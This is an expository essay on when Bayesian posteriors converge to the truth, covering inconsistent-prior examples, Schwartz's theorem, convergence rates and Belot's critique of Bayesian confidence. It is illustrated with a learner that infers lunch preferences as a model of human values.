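An exponential prior with rate 1 has a density proportional to exp(−α), so its logarithm falls with slope 1. The evidence pushes α up and the prior pushes it down. The two balance where

1/t − ln(1 + 1/t) = 1,

which gives t ≈ 0.466. So α grows in proportion to the data, and the share of H never vanishes. The posterior converges to a mixture of about 68% truth and 32% H.

| Prior on α | Most probable α after N observations | Final belief |
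|---|---|---|
| Half-normal with scale 1 | about √N | the truth |
| Exponential with rate 1 | about 0.466 N | 68% truth, 32% H |
| Half-Cauchy | about N²/4 | H alone |

A half-normal prior is the positive half of a bell curve. It falls off so fast that α grows only like the square root of N, and H's share is about 1% after 10,000 observations. A half-Cauchy prior falls off so slowly that the evidence easily outweighs it, and H's share is already about 96% after 100 observations.

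Priors that assume less about α do worse here. If a designer replaces the exponential prior with one ten times as spread out, the balance moves to t ≈ 1.94, and H keeps a share of about 66% forever.

Linero found this mistake while reviewing another researcher's work. The researcher wanted to express ignorance about the weight of a prior guess, in a model where each of many groups had its own distribution and all the groups shared the guess. A company that learns the habits of many users could easily build the same model. Linero adds that most colleagues he told about the example hadn't known such a simple one existed.

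The repairs are also simple. The learner can choose α by how well the resulting estimate predicts observations it has set aside, or it can blur each point of the discrete distribution into a small smooth curve so that it no longer expects exact ties. In the lunch example, even rounding the times to the nearest minute would help, because ties would then appear and α would stay small.

### A target and an error

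The most famous example concerns a quantity that people estimate all the time. Each observation is a fixed target plus a random error:

observation = target + error.

The learner wants to know the target from observations whose errors are independent and come from one distribution, which is symmetric around zero but otherwise unknown. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates of Location*, showed that a Bayesian learner can fail at this with a prior that a practising Bayesian, S. R. Dalal, had proposed in 1979. The target has a bell-shaped prior, and the error distribution has a Dirichlet prior, adjusted so that every draw is symmetric. Diaconis and Freedman centred the Dirichlet prior on a Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped but has much heavier tails than the normal.

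Ties matter here too, because if all the observations are distinct, the model provides almost no way to learn the shape of the errors while estimating the target. The estimate is a weighted average of one that treats the errors as if they came from the Cauchy distribution and one that averages the midpoints of pairs of observations. The learner fails for those error distributions where the Cauchy estimate dominates as the data grow.

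To see how, let the true target be 0 and let each error be +a or −a with equal probability. The Cauchy density of an observation x, when the target is θ, is proportional to 1/(1 + (x − θ)²). The average negative log-likelihood per observation, leaving out a constant, is then

½ ln(1 + (a − θ)²) + ½ ln(1 + (a + θ)²).

The best-fitting θ makes this as small as possible. Adding the two logarithms turns the expression into half the logarithm of a product, and multiplying out the product gives

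(1 + (a − θ)²)(1 + (a + θ)²) = (θ² − (a² − 1))² + 4a².

If a is greater than 1, the square on the right is zero at θ = √(a² − 1) and θ = −√(a² − 1). The true target, 0, is then a local maximum of the misfit, so every other value close to it fits better.

For a = 2, the best-fitting targets are about 1.73 and −1.73. The product is 16 there and 25 at zero, so each observation favours the two wrong answers over the truth by a factor of √(25/16), or 1.25, on average. After a hundred observations, the factor is nearly 5 billion. Because the Cauchy distribution has heavy tails, a distant observation lowers the likelihood fairly little. The learner therefore gets a better fit by placing the target close to one cluster and treating the other as outliers than by placing it halfway between them.

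The learner keeps switching between the two wrong answers forever. Each observation of +2 multiplies the odds for 1.73 over −1.73 by about 14, and each observation of −2 divides them by the same amount, so a surplus of two observations on one side is enough for odds of almost 200 to 1. The surplus is a random walk without drift, like the log-odds for the indifferent person at lunch, so it never stays on one side for good.

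Errors with only two possible values would produce many ties, so Diaconis and Freedman smoothed the error distribution into a density with three peaks, the highest at zero. For large samples, the estimate is close to either γ or −γ, for some number γ, each with probability near one half. The mean and the median of the observations both converge to the true target under this density.

### What this could mean for a human model

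Purely as an illustration, let the target be what a person wants and the error be how far they miss it. Suppose the person wants a 600-calorie lunch. On a few days they eat exactly that, but on most days they eat around 800 or around 400 calories, equally often. A learner observes the lunches and tries to infer the target, using the prior above with 100 calories as the unit of the Cauchy distribution.

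If the few exact lunches have little influence, the learner's estimate will swing between roughly 770 and 430. A system that used this estimate to order lunch would serve too much food for months, then too little, and would be very confident each time. Simply averaging the lunches would give 600.

Diaconis and Freedman also show that the Bayes estimate is consistent, even with the Cauchy guess, if the true error density rises to a single peak and then falls, so that small errors are always more common than larger ones. In the lunch example, the person would usually come close to 600 and rarely miss by a lot. Many human errors fit this pattern, but those caused by a habit of overcorrecting do not.

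The designer can also centre the prior on a normal distribution instead of the Cauchy. The estimate is then consistent for every symmetric error density that Freedman and Diaconis consider, because the normal likelihood is highest at the mean of the observations. This goes against the common advice to use heavy-tailed distributions for robustness against outliers. That advice works well when the distant observations are outliers, but in this example they make up most of the data.

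*The second coming of Cauchy* (Yao, 2019) questions whether the Cauchy version is the one that fails. Yao had used almost the same example to make the opposite point. He argues that if the data form two separate clusters, an estimate halfway between them describes hardly any observations, so a posterior that concentrates there seems worse than one that finds a cluster. Which posterior is better depends on what the target means. Someone who eats 400 calories at lunch on some days and 800 on others may want 600 and keep missing it, or may want a small lunch some days and a large one on others. The assumption of symmetric errors rules out the second reading before any data arrive. Diaconis and Freedman's learner is wrong only given that assumption, and observing the lunches alone can't confirm the assumption.

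### "Nobody would ever use a prior like that"

Diaconis and Freedman report that Bayesians tended to react to the 1963 example in these words. They concede that Freedman had constructed it "with malice aforethought". They responded by looking for failures among priors that people did use or recommend. It therefore matters that the 1983 example resembles Jeffreys's priors and that the prior for the target came from Dalal.

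Diaconis and Freedman later found another case in regression, where the learner predicts a response from a list of features, and they summarise it in *Consistency of Bayes estimates for nonparametric regression*. In the canteen example, each lunch comes with an endless list of yes-or-no circumstances, such as whether it is raining and whether it is a Friday. The learner considers a series of theories. Theory 0 is that none of the circumstances matter, so a single unknown probability of pastry applies to every lunch. Theory k is that only the first k matter, with a separate unknown probability for each of their 2^k combinations. All of these probabilities have flat priors between 0 and 1. The theories' prior weights decline with k, as they would for somebody who prefers simple explanations.

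This learner converges to the truth for every person who doesn't choose by tossing a fair coin. For a person who does, convergence depends on how fast the weights decline. The posterior is inconsistent if theory k has a weight proportional to 1/(k + 1)², but consistent if the weight is proportional to 1/2^k.

This occurs because theory n happens to make the same predictions as a fair coin. Suppose the data consist of 2^n lunches, one for each combination of the first n circumstances. Under theory n, each lunch has its own unknown probability of pastry, and a flat prior over that probability predicts pastry with a chance of exactly one half. Theory 0 is true, but under it the learner has to estimate the single probability from the data, which lowers the theory's likelihood. With N lunches, the likelihood of theory n is higher by a factor of about 0.8 × √N.

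After 1,024 lunches that factor is about 26, and after a million it is about 820. Every theory beyond n has the same advantage because it also assigns each lunch its own probability. With weights of 1/(k + 1)², these theories together are favored over theory 0 by about 2.4 to 1 after 1,024 lunches and about 40 to 1 after a million. With weights of 1/2^k, theory 0 is favored by about 20 to 1 after 1,024 lunches and about 640 to 1 after a million.

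So a learner with the slowly declining weights comes to believe that an indifferent person has preferences that depend on a great many details of the day. Its forecasts remain almost as accurate, because most of its posterior probability goes to theories so detailed that no earlier lunch matches a new one, and for a new lunch those theories predict pastry with probability one half. Checking only the forecasts would therefore not reveal the false belief.

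Diaconis and Freedman suggest that this kind of failure happens only by coincidence, when averaging over the simple distributions gives another distribution of the same kind. Averaging coins of different biases gives another coin, for example, but averaging normal distributions with different means and the same variance doesn't give a normal distribution with that variance. Diaconis and Freedman prove that the corresponding prior for normally distributed responses is consistent everywhere. The failure returns with improper flat priors, which spread their weight evenly over the whole number line, and it then affects every possible truth unless the weights on the complex theories decline extremely fast.

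The reply that such priors are unrealistic also has a modern version. Bariletto and Walker (2025), in *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency*, study learners that estimate a probability density. They assume the condition in Schwartz's theorem, that the prior gives positive probability to hypotheses within any KL divergence of the truth, however small. This guarantees convergence in a weak sense, in which the learner gets the probability of every interval right. They ask when the learner can still get the density itself wrong, and they know of only one example, which Andrew Barron published in 1988.

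In Barron's example, the truth is the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Half of the prior probability goes to densities that jump rapidly between 0 and 2. Such a density looks uniform when averaged over any interval of reasonable length, but it is wrong at every point. The posterior infinitely often puts nearly all its probability on these densities. Barron designed the prior to fail at the uniform distribution, and it is consistent at every other density in the model. Bariletto and Walker prove that in a broad class of models any failure of this kind requires a similar match between the prior and the truth, and they conclude that nobody could produce one without knowing the truth in advance.

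This is a strong reply for the models it covers, but the condition on KL divergence excludes several of the cases above. Linero's prior doesn't meet it, because every distribution drawn from a Dirichlet process is discrete and the truth is continuous. Linero's analyst made this mistake without knowing the truth or trying to cause trouble. The regression prior does meet the condition for the fair coin, since theory 0 has positive weight and includes biases arbitrarily close to one half. However, Bariletto and Walker also require independent draws from one distribution, and the lunches in that example are not independent because they cover every combination of circumstances exactly once.

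Some also objected that the learner in the target example had in effect ruled out the truth, because the Dirichlet prior produces only discrete distributions and a smooth error density therefore lies outside its support. Diaconis and Freedman answer that the density does lie in the support, since every neighbourhood of it has positive prior probability. They add that a Dirichlet prior gives probability zero to every particular distribution, so after a failure one can always find some property that distinguishes the truth from the hypotheses the prior favours.

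All these results concern unlimited data, which no system will ever have. Diaconis and Freedman expected the problems to appear in large finite samples too, if the number of unknowns is also large. They had not proved this, and they say they gave results about the limit because finite samples were hard to analyse. They argue that a Bayesian method does well for most truths when "most" is measured by its own prior, but a set that is large by one measure can be tiny by another. Bayesians usually rely on the data to outweigh the prior, but in problems with many dimensions this may happen very slowly or not at all.

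Freedman and Diaconis accept that a statistician who really has a precise prior should use it, and need not worry about failures to which that prior gives probability zero. But people seldom have precise opinions about thousands of unknowns. They know a few rough facts, many priors fit those facts, and they choose one because it makes the calculation easy. The designer of a human model is probably in the same position. Few designers would have a considered opinion on whether the weight of a theory about someone's lunches should fall like 1/(k + 1)² or like 1/2^k.

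## Conditions that guarantee convergence at a particular truth

Designers who have no opinion about such details need to know when they are harmless. Doob's theorem doesn't settle this for any particular truth, so the theorems in this section start from one fixed truth. Here, "almost surely" means with probability 1 under the distribution of that truth.

### When finitely many numbers describe a person

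In smooth models with finitely many dimensions, designers only have to keep the truth in the prior's support. The typical error then shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of observations, so halving the error takes four times as many observations. For the lunch learner with a nearly flat prior, the posterior's standard deviation is about 1/√(0.21n), where 0.21 is 0.7 × 0.3. That is 0.69 after ten lunches and 0.05 after 1,900.

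The Bernstein-von Mises theorem says that, in a smooth model, the posterior approaches a bell curve as data accumulate if the true value lies inside the hypothesis set, not on its edge, and the prior density is positive and continuous around that value. The curve is centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, and its width matches how much that estimate varies from one data set to another. An interval to which the learner gives 95% probability therefore contains the true value in about 95% of data sets, so the learner's confidence is right as well as its eventual answer.

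The prior's influence also disappears as lunches accumulate. Suppose the prior for the value difference is a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation 1. After ten lunches, seven of them pastries, this prior pulls the estimate from 0.847 down to about 0.6. After 1,900 lunches, 70% of them pastries, it moves the estimate by about 0.002.

### Schwartz's theorem

Lorraine Schwartz's 1965 theorem also applies to hypothesis sets of infinite dimension. Suppose the observations are independent draws from a true distribution P₀, and let U be a neighbourhood of P₀. The theorem has two conditions.

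- **Prior condition.** For every δ > 0, however small, the hypotheses P with KL(P₀, P) < δ have positive prior probability. Statisticians then say that P₀ is in the KL support of the prior.
- **Testing condition.** Some rule can look at the first n observations and decide between "the truth is P₀" and "the truth is outside U". As n grows, its probability of error tends to zero under P₀, and so does its largest probability of error under any hypothesis outside U.

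Then posterior(U | first n observations) → 1, almost surely under P₀. The test only has to exist. Nobody has to run it, and nobody could, because it depends on the unknown truth.

To see why this works, let R(P) be the likelihood of P divided by the likelihood of the truth. The posterior probability outside U is then

(prior average of R(P), counting only hypotheses outside U) / (prior average of R(P) over all hypotheses).

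The prior condition keeps the denominator from shrinking too fast. If a hypothesis has divergence below δ, its log-likelihood falls below the truth's by at most δ per observation on average, so its likelihood ratio stays above roughly exp(−δn). The denominator is therefore at least about exp(−δn) times the prior probability of all such hypotheses. Since δ can be as small as we like, the denominator shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

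The testing condition makes the numerator shrink exponentially. For a hypothesis P outside U, the test errs on the data sets where it accepts P₀. If we average R(P) over these data sets under the true distribution, the likelihood of the truth cancels, leaving the probability of error under P. This probability is small for every P outside U at once, and it falls exponentially if we split the data into blocks, test each block and take a majority vote. The remaining data sets, for which the test wrongly rejects P₀, eventually stop occurring.

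For example, suppose the hypotheses within a divergence of 0.01 have a combined prior probability of one in a million, and the test's error is exp(−0.05n). The posterior probability outside U is then roughly 1,000,000 × exp(−0.04n), which drops below 1% after about 460 observations. With a prior probability of one in a trillion, it takes about 810.

An online tutorial, *Schwartz's Theorem and weak posterior consistency*, shows that the testing condition always holds if the learner only has to get the probabilities of intervals right. Suppose 40% of lunches really start before half past twelve, and the test must distinguish this from hypotheses that put the share at 50% or more. The test can count early lunches and reject the 40% hypothesis if more than 45% are early. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded quantities strays from its expected value, shows that the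 probability of each kind of error is at most exp(−0.005n) after n lunches, or about 5% after 600. For this weak form of convergence, designers need to check only the prior condition.

### Which condition the inconsistent priors break

In the simplified version of Freedman's example, every truncated copy of the truth gives probability zero to numbers that can occur under the truth, so its KL divergence from the truth is infinite. The false geometric distribution has a divergence of about 2.2. The prior therefore gives probability zero to the set of hypotheses within a divergence of 2. A KL neighbourhood, unlike an ordinary one, depends on the whole tail of the distribution.

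Barron, Schervish and Wasserman (1999) point out in *The Consistency of Posterior Distributions in Nonparametric Problems* that the prior in Diaconis and Freedman's target example breaks the same condition as Linero's prior.

Schwartz's interval example violates the testing condition instead. The truth is h = 1, and the interval for a hypothesis h ends at 2/h, so the divergence is ln(2/h). This is close to zero for h just under 2, and such hypotheses have positive prior probability. But no test can separate h = 1 from all of them at once, because their intervals end arbitrarily close to 1.

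The posterior can converge to the truth even when the prior violates Schwartz's condition. It does so when the truncated copies have weights proportional to 2^(−m), although every copy's divergence is still infinite. Kleijn gives a more natural example, which is like a canteen that serves lunch for exactly one hour, starting at an unknown time. Two possible starting times are infinitely far apart in KL divergence even if they differ by only a second, because each allows lunches at times the other rules out. No prior can meet Schwartz's condition here, but the posterior is still consistent. A model that violates the condition therefore deserves a closer look, but it won't necessarily fail.

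### When weak convergence is too little

Barron and colleagues object that a weak neighbourhood of the truth contains many distributions that do not resemble the truth in any practical sense. A stricter measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, however complicated. It also limits the loss from acting on a wrong belief. If a plan's outcomes are scored from 0 to 1, its expected scores under two distributions differ by at most their total variation distance. Weak convergence gives no such limit when small details can change the score abruptly.

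*Topics in Nonparametric Bayesian Statistics* (2026) raises the opposite possibility, that weak convergence may be enough. A learner that gets the probability of every interval right has learned the cumulative distribution, and the density is the slope of that distribution. The dispute matters for quantities such as times and amounts, but not for choices from a menu, because the two kinds of convergence are the same when the possible observations are countable.

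The jagged densities in Barron's example show how a learner can get the density wrong. Those at level N divide the range from 0 to 1 into 2N² equal pieces and take the value 2 on half of them and 0 on the rest. Their total variation distance from the uniform truth is always one half. After n observations, about 2^(−n) of the very finely divided ones equal 2 at every observed point, and each of these has 2^n times the likelihood of the truth, so the two factors cancel. Since level N has a prior weight proportional to 1/N², the jagged densities keep a combined weight of order 1/n. The smooth hypotheses near the truth have so little prior probability that their weight falls below about exp(−2√n) for infinitely many n. At n = 100, 1/n is 0.01 and exp(−2√n) is about two in a billion.

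To rule this out, Barron and colleagues keep the prior condition and add a limit on rough densities. For each sample size n, designers divide the hypothesis set into a manageable part and a remainder whose prior probability is exponentially small, at most c₁ × exp(−c₂n). Every density in the manageable part must lie below some function on a list of at most exp(cn) functions, each with a total area barely above 1. The length of the list matters because each function needs its own test. If the error of each test is exp(−vn) with v greater than c, the combined error is at most exp((c − v)n), which tends to zero.

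Barron's prior fails this requirement. Level N contains about 4^(N²) densities, so a list of length exp(cn) can cover levels only up to a multiple of √n. The levels beyond that together have prior probability of order 1/√n, which is not exponentially small. Weights that fell exponentially in N² would solve the problem.

*Criteria for posterior consistency and convergence at a rate* (Kleijn and Zhao, 2017) describes an alternative, found by Walker in 2004, that needs no finite list. Designers cover the hypothesis set with countably many small balls and check that the square roots of the balls' prior probabilities have a finite sum.

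### Rates in rich models

Kleijn and Zhao also state the standard theorem on convergence rates, which Ghosal, Ghosh and van der Vaart published in 2000. The theorem replaces the fixed neighbourhood with one whose radius r shrinks as n grows.

- The prior probability of hypotheses within a KL divergence of r² must be at least exp(−Cnr²). The theorem puts a similar limit on the average squared log-likelihood ratio of these hypotheses.
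- At most exp(nr²) balls of radius r must cover the manageable part of the hypothesis set.
- The remainder must have a prior probability of at most exp(−(C + 4)nr²).

The posterior then puts nearly all its probability within a constant multiple of r from the truth. The speed of convergence therefore depends on how much prior probability lies near the truth, while consistency requires only that there be some. If d numbers describe a hypothesis, a ball of radius r around the truth has a prior probability of about r^d, and the first requirement allows an r of about √(d ln n / n), which is the usual rate apart from the logarithm.

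Richer models converge more slowly. If the learner has to estimate an unknown twice-differentiable function of k features from n observations, the best achievable error shrinks like n^(−2/(4+k)). Halving the error then takes about 5.7 times as much data with one feature and 128 times as much with ten.

The learner's stated confidence can also be wrong in these models. Freedman showed in 1999 that the Bernstein-von Mises theorem can fail drastically even in very simple infinite-dimensional problems, as Shalizi notes in *Frequentist Consistency of Bayesian Procedures*. A region with 95% posterior probability may then contain the truth much less than 95% of the time. Kleijn proves that, with a suitable prior, statisticians can enlarge such regions so that they contain the truth with probability tending to 1.

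### What has to go wrong

Two papers from 2025 narrow down how a posterior can fail to converge to the truth once the prior condition holds. *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (Bariletto, Flores and Walker, 2025) studies models with finitely many dimensions. The usual guarantees for these models go back to a 1969 paper, which adapted them from maximum likelihood theory. These guarantees require that all hypotheses rule out the same observations, that the log-likelihood change smoothly with the parameter, and that parameters far from the truth fit clearly worse.

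Bariletto and colleagues replace these requirements with a single condition, which they call sequential identifiability. It requires that whenever the distributions of a sequence of hypotheses converge weakly to the true distribution, their parameters converge to the true parameter. By Schwartz's theorem, the posterior already concentrates on hypotheses whose distributions are close to the true one. Under sequential identifiability, only parameters near the true parameter have such distributions, so the posterior must concentrate near the true parameter.

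Their example is a family of densities on [0, 1], proportional to 1 + cos(θx). At θ = 0 the density is uniform. At a very large θ the density has so many narrow waves that it again looks uniform over any interval of reasonable length, so sequential identifiability fails at the uniform distribution. Sequential identifiability holds at every positive θ, and the posterior is consistent there for any prior with full support. Maximum likelihood can fail at these values, because some enormous θ puts a wave crest close to every observation. Even at the uniform distribution, the posterior is consistent if the prior for large θ meets a very mild condition.

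They also prove that sequential identifiability can fail only if the model contains densities that oscillate around the true one more and more often, without limit. Mixtures of a fixed number of bell curves cannot oscillate this way, but infinite mixtures can, so the result does little to rule out failure in rich models.

Bariletto and Walker study models, including some rich ones, in which the likelihood ratio grows no faster than a fixed exponential rate. They show that an inconsistent posterior must keep returning to densities that fit the data better than the truth by a factor of about exp(γn), for some positive γ. The prior probability of these densities must repeatedly be close to exp(−γn). If it were much smaller, the better fit could not make up for it, and it cannot be much larger because the average likelihood ratio under the true distribution is 1. In Barron's example, the factor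 is 2^n and the prior probability is close to 2^(−n).

The theorem establishes this match between prior and truth, but whether the match could arise by accident is a judgement about how people choose priors. The regression prior, which the theorem does not cover, matched a fair coin by accident. Such coincidences seem most likely when the truth is simple, such as exact indifference. Bariletto and Walker leave models with unbounded likelihood ratios, including many infinite mixtures, to future work.

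### Two human models

Suppose a canteen system shows people pairs of lunches and records their choices. In the simpler human model, a lunch's value is a weighted sum of a fixed number of features, such as price and calories. The person chooses by the Boltzmann rule with b = 1, and the learner has to find the weights.

A bell-shaped prior over the weights meets the prior condition whatever the true weights are. If a hypothesis's value difference between two lunches is off by D, its KL divergence for that comparison is at most D²/8, so weights close to the true ones always have a small divergence.

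Whether the testing condition holds depends on the pairs. If organic lunches always cost exactly two euros more, no number of picks can separate a taste for organic food from a taste for spending money. If the differences in two features have a correlation of 0.95, the weights can still be learned, but estimating either one takes roughly ten times as many comparisons as it would without the correlation. If the pairs vary in every feature independently, extreme weights cannot produce the same pattern of picks as moderate ones, because they would make some of the picks almost certain. The posterior is then consistent, and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

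The other model does not assume a particular pattern of error. The probability of picking lunch A over lunch B still increases with the value difference, but the learner has to find the curve as well as the weights. Doubling all the weights and stretching the curve to match gives the same predictions, so the designers have to fix the unit, for instance by setting one weight to 1.

The prior also has to allow for the mistakes that people make. Suppose it rules out anyone picking a lunch worth three units less than the alternative. If someone does, every hypothesis may have a likelihood of zero, and Bayes' rule then divides zero by zero. Kleijn and Zhao describe the same breakdown for an analyst who wrongly assumes that all errors in a regression are positive.

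Tamer and Walker (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models*, study models with even weaker assumptions about why people choose as they do. They put the prior on the choice probabilities, using random smooth curves, then derive the preferences compatible with them. They prove that, under suitable conditions, the posterior for the choice probabilities converges to the truth and the set of compatible preferences converges to the true set. That set can be large. For example, if the model assumes only that people pick the better option more than half the time, a 70% rate of choosing pastry over salad shows that pastry is worth more, but the difference could be any positive number.

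Before any data arrive, designers of either model can check that the prior covers what they intend, that the unit is fixed and, if they choose the pairs, that the features vary separately. They can verify the prior condition for all possible weights at once if the number of features is fixed, but only for a class of curves, such as smooth ones, if the error curve is open. Whether a real person's curve belongs to that class depends on the unknown truth, and so does the rate of convergence, because rougher curves take longer to learn. In both models, whether any hypothesis describes the person at all also depends on the truth.

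The data can later reveal some of these errors. Bariletto and colleagues suggest watching whether the posterior drifts towards extreme parameter values. Tamer and Walker use the posterior probability that no preferences are compatible with the choice probabilities. They prove that this check detects a wrong model if the true choice probabilities are incompatible with every preference the model allows. However, the check would miss the error in the case of the salad lover who gives in to the smell of pastry, because the same picks are compatible with a preference for pastry.

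## Whether a learner's certainty that it will converge is evidence that it will

By Doob's theorem, a Bayesian learner is certain that its beliefs will converge to the truth, even if its designers gave zero probability to anyone preferring salad. A learner with a bell-shaped prior over all preferences is equally certain, but only this second learner will ever recognise a person who prefers salad. Evidence for a claim has to be more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. A Bayesian learner is certain of success whether or not it will converge, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and an observer's odds that it will converge should not change.

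The learner's certainty that it will converge carries over to a designer whose own prior gives probability zero to every set of hypotheses to which the learner gives probability zero. But a designer who thinks that 10% of people prefer salad can't rely on the certainty of a learner that gives such people probability zero.

In *Pride and Probability*, Zaffora Blando (2024) cites the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who argues that a Bayesian learner can't sensibly ask why the truth should lie outside a set of measure zero, because the measure is the learner's own degree of belief. Zaffora Blando concludes that Bayesians can't be sceptics about learning from experience, but that this doesn't guarantee, from an outside point of view, that they will converge to the truth.

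### Belot's sequences

The philosopher Gordon Belot considers this certainty a defect in Bayesianism as an account of rationality. His paper *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013) describes a learner that sees an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time. The learner has to judge whether the whole sequence has some property, such as being periodic or eventually constant. Any finite beginning is compatible with both answers.

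In the canteen, the question could be whether a person will at some point settle on pastry for good. Suppose a learner gives 50% to the hypothesis that the person tosses a fair coin at every lunch forever. The other 50% goes to people who toss a coin for the first k lunches and have pastry ever after, with half of it on k = 0, a quarter on k = 1, and so on. If the last salad was at lunch m, then after n lunches the odds that the person has settled or will settle are about

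(2/3) × 2^(n − 2m) to 1,

as long as the run of pastries since then is not very short. The learner therefore needs a run slightly longer than the whole record before it.

Now suppose the person has salad only at lunches 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. After nine pastries, the learner is 99.7% sure that the person settles on pastry. The salad at lunch 10 lowers this to 0.1%. The belief passes 50% again at lunch 21 and is extremely close to 100% by lunch 99, but the salad at lunch 100 lowers it to almost zero. The belief keeps rising and falling like this forever, although the learner initially assigned probability 1 to converging to the right answer.

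Belot calls a prior open-minded about such a question if, after any finite record, some continuations would raise the probability of "yes" to at least one half and others would lower it below one half. He proves that an open-minded learner's probability keeps crossing one half on a topologically typical set of sequences, meaning one whose complement is of the first category. This notion of size can be described with a game in which two players take turns extending the record by a block of lunches of any finite length. A set of records is typical exactly when the player who moves second can force the finished record into it. To keep the probability of the learner above crossing one half, the second player adds pastries at every turn until that probability passes one half, then adds a salad.

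Priors that aren't open-minded fail too. With such a prior, the learner's judgement never changes after some finite record, even though it is wrong for some ways the record could continue. For example, a learner certain that the person tosses a coin forever is wrong only about people who do settle. These people form a countable set, but the learner will never recognise any of them.

Belot's complaint is that a Bayesian has to give probability zero to failing at a hard problem. He doesn't blame Bayesianism for the failure itself, since any method for which finite evidence never settles the answer for good fails just as typically. Bayesians are as confident about the hard problem as they are about estimating the bias of a coin, which they can do whatever the bias is. They give failure a positive probability only when the data can't distinguish the hypotheses, as when someone has to tell from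 the tosses alone whether the coin is a nickel or a dime.

Belot argues that the troublesome sequences can't be dismissed as sceptical fantasies, because observation eventually rules out every false sequence in this problem, which is not true of ordinary sceptical scenarios. Belot also argues against forbidding open-minded priors, using the example of an astronomer who records, second by second, which of two points on Saturn's moon Hyperion is closer to the centre of Saturn. The astronomer thinks the motion is probably chaotic but possibly periodic in some very complicated way, and it would be odd if rationality required some finite record to settle the matter for good.

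Banning such priors wouldn't remove the problem. Suppose a learner forecasts the chance of snow each day. Its forecasts are calibrated in Belot's sense if, in the long run, the average forecast matches the share of snowy days, both among days when it gives snow at least a 50% chance and among the other days. Every Bayesian forecaster is certain that it will be calibrated, yet fails to be on a typical sequence of snowy and snowless days. The second player in the game can force this failure by making it snow on exactly those days when the forecast is below 50%.

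### Whether typical means likely

The most direct reply to Belot is that topological size doesn't measure how likely anything is. Zaffora Blando quotes Simon Huttegger's 2015 argument that topology is a theory of closeness and limits, probability is a theory of rational belief, and no general principle connects the two in the way Belot needs.

The example of a fair coin supports Huttegger. With probability 1, the share of heads tends to one half, but the sequences where this happens form a set of the first category. The second player in the game can add heads until they make up 99% of the record, add tails on the next turn until heads make up 1%, and keep alternating. A typical sequence therefore has no long-run share of heads. Anyone who treated typical sequences as likely would have to expect people to eat almost nothing but pastry for years and then almost nothing but salad for far longer.

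Jessi Cisewski and colleagues argued along these lines in 2018. They took Belot to require that nobody give probability 1 to a set of the first category, which would forbid believing that a coin is fair. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, respond that Belot needs only a much weaker premise, that it is sometimes permissible to give positive probability to failure when failure is typical. They mention that Belot himself suggested the fair coin to them as an objection to the stronger premise. Still, they sympathize with Huttegger's reply, and say that a convincing version of the argument would have to explain when confidence should follow topological typicality.

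Convergence also depends on the question. Zaffora Blando proves that a learner whose prior gives positive probability to every finite record converges on every sequence if the quantity it estimates is continuous, meaning that a long enough finite record fixes its value as closely as one likes. This result covers whether the person has pastry at least 200 times in the next year, but not whether they ever settle. It doesn't cover the long-run share of pastry either, because the first thousand lunches place no limit on that share. The lunch learner can estimate the share only because its designers assumed that every lunch is an independent draw with the same probabilities, and that assumption excludes almost all sequences in the topological sense.

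Belot's construction shows that a learner's confidence doesn't fall when the problem gets harder, so designers can't use that confidence to tell a hard problem from an easy one. The construction gives no reason, however, to expect a value learner to fail.

### Priors that leave room for doubt

Another way to answer Belot is to change the rules of probability so that a Bayesian can be modest. The usual rules include countable additivity, which says that the probability that one of countably many mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. The statistician Bruno de Finetti denied that probabilities must obey this rule, because it rules out a fair lottery with one ticket for every whole number. The tickets' probabilities would have to sum to one, but the sum is infinite if each ticket has the same positive probability and zero if each has probability zero. Finite additivity,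 which applies the rule only to finitely many events, allows such a lottery.

Elga (2015) points out in *Bayesian humility* that the convergence theorems depend on countable additivity, so Bayesians who drop it may count even extreme humility as rational. Cisewski and colleagues object that Elga's example is modest about one event but still immodest about a related one. Nielsen and Stewart answer that Belot asked only for some modesty to be permissible. They also prove the stronger result that, whatever probabilities a learner assigns to finite records, some finitely additive prior matches them all and gives probability 1 to every typical set.

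We can use this result to make the learner from the pastry example modest, by mixing such a prior equally with the original one. Alone, such a prior would be certain that the person never settles, because the records that end in pastry forever form a countable set. The mixture gives at least 50% probability to records on which its own belief never converges to the truth. It forecasts every finite stretch of lunches exactly as the original learner does, so observing its forecasts could not reveal that it is modest. It also learns less, because its belief that a person has settled can never rise above 50%, even if the person has.

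A machine couldn't fully represent such a prior. *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* (Lopez-Wild, 2026) proves that no probability measure that is only finitely additive is computable. A program could calculate the prior's forecasts for finite records, but those forecasts are the same with or without doubt about convergence.

Brian Weatherson proposes representing an opinion by a set of priors instead of a single one, an option Zaffora Blando also lists. Someone might hold both the prior on which people always toss coins and the one on which half of them settle. The second prior gives a 50% chance that a learner using only the first will fail. Using a set is closer to what designers need, because the doubt comes from comparing one prior with another.

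### When learners come to agree

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the standard theorem about such comparisons in 1962. As Diaconis and Freedman present it, the theorem concerns two Bayesians who watch the same data and assign probability zero to exactly the same events, a condition called mutual absolute continuity. Almost surely under either one's prior, their forecasts of the entire future then merge, meaning that the total variation distance between them tends to zero.

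Two lunch learners with bell-shaped priors centred on different values meet this condition. But the condition also covers events that depend on infinitely many observations, so people who seem to agree about what is possible can easily violate it. For example, a learner with a bell-shaped prior gives probability 0 to a long-run pastry share of exactly 70%, while someone who knows the true chance is 70% gives it probability 1. The total variation distance between their forecasts of the whole future therefore stays at 1, even though the learner's forecasts for any fixed number of future lunches, such as next week's, become arbitrarily accurate.

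In rich models, the condition usually fails. Suppose two learners use stick-breaking priors, one with fractions that average 1/2 and the other with fractions that average 1/3. The first learner gives probability 1 to the average over infinitely many pieces being 1/2, and the second gives probability 1 to it being 1/3. Each therefore gives probability 0 to what the other considers certain, yet both priors are consistent at every distribution.

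Merging also doesn't imply that the shared beliefs are true. Two learners that both rule out a preference for salad can come to agree completely about a salad lover and both be wrong.

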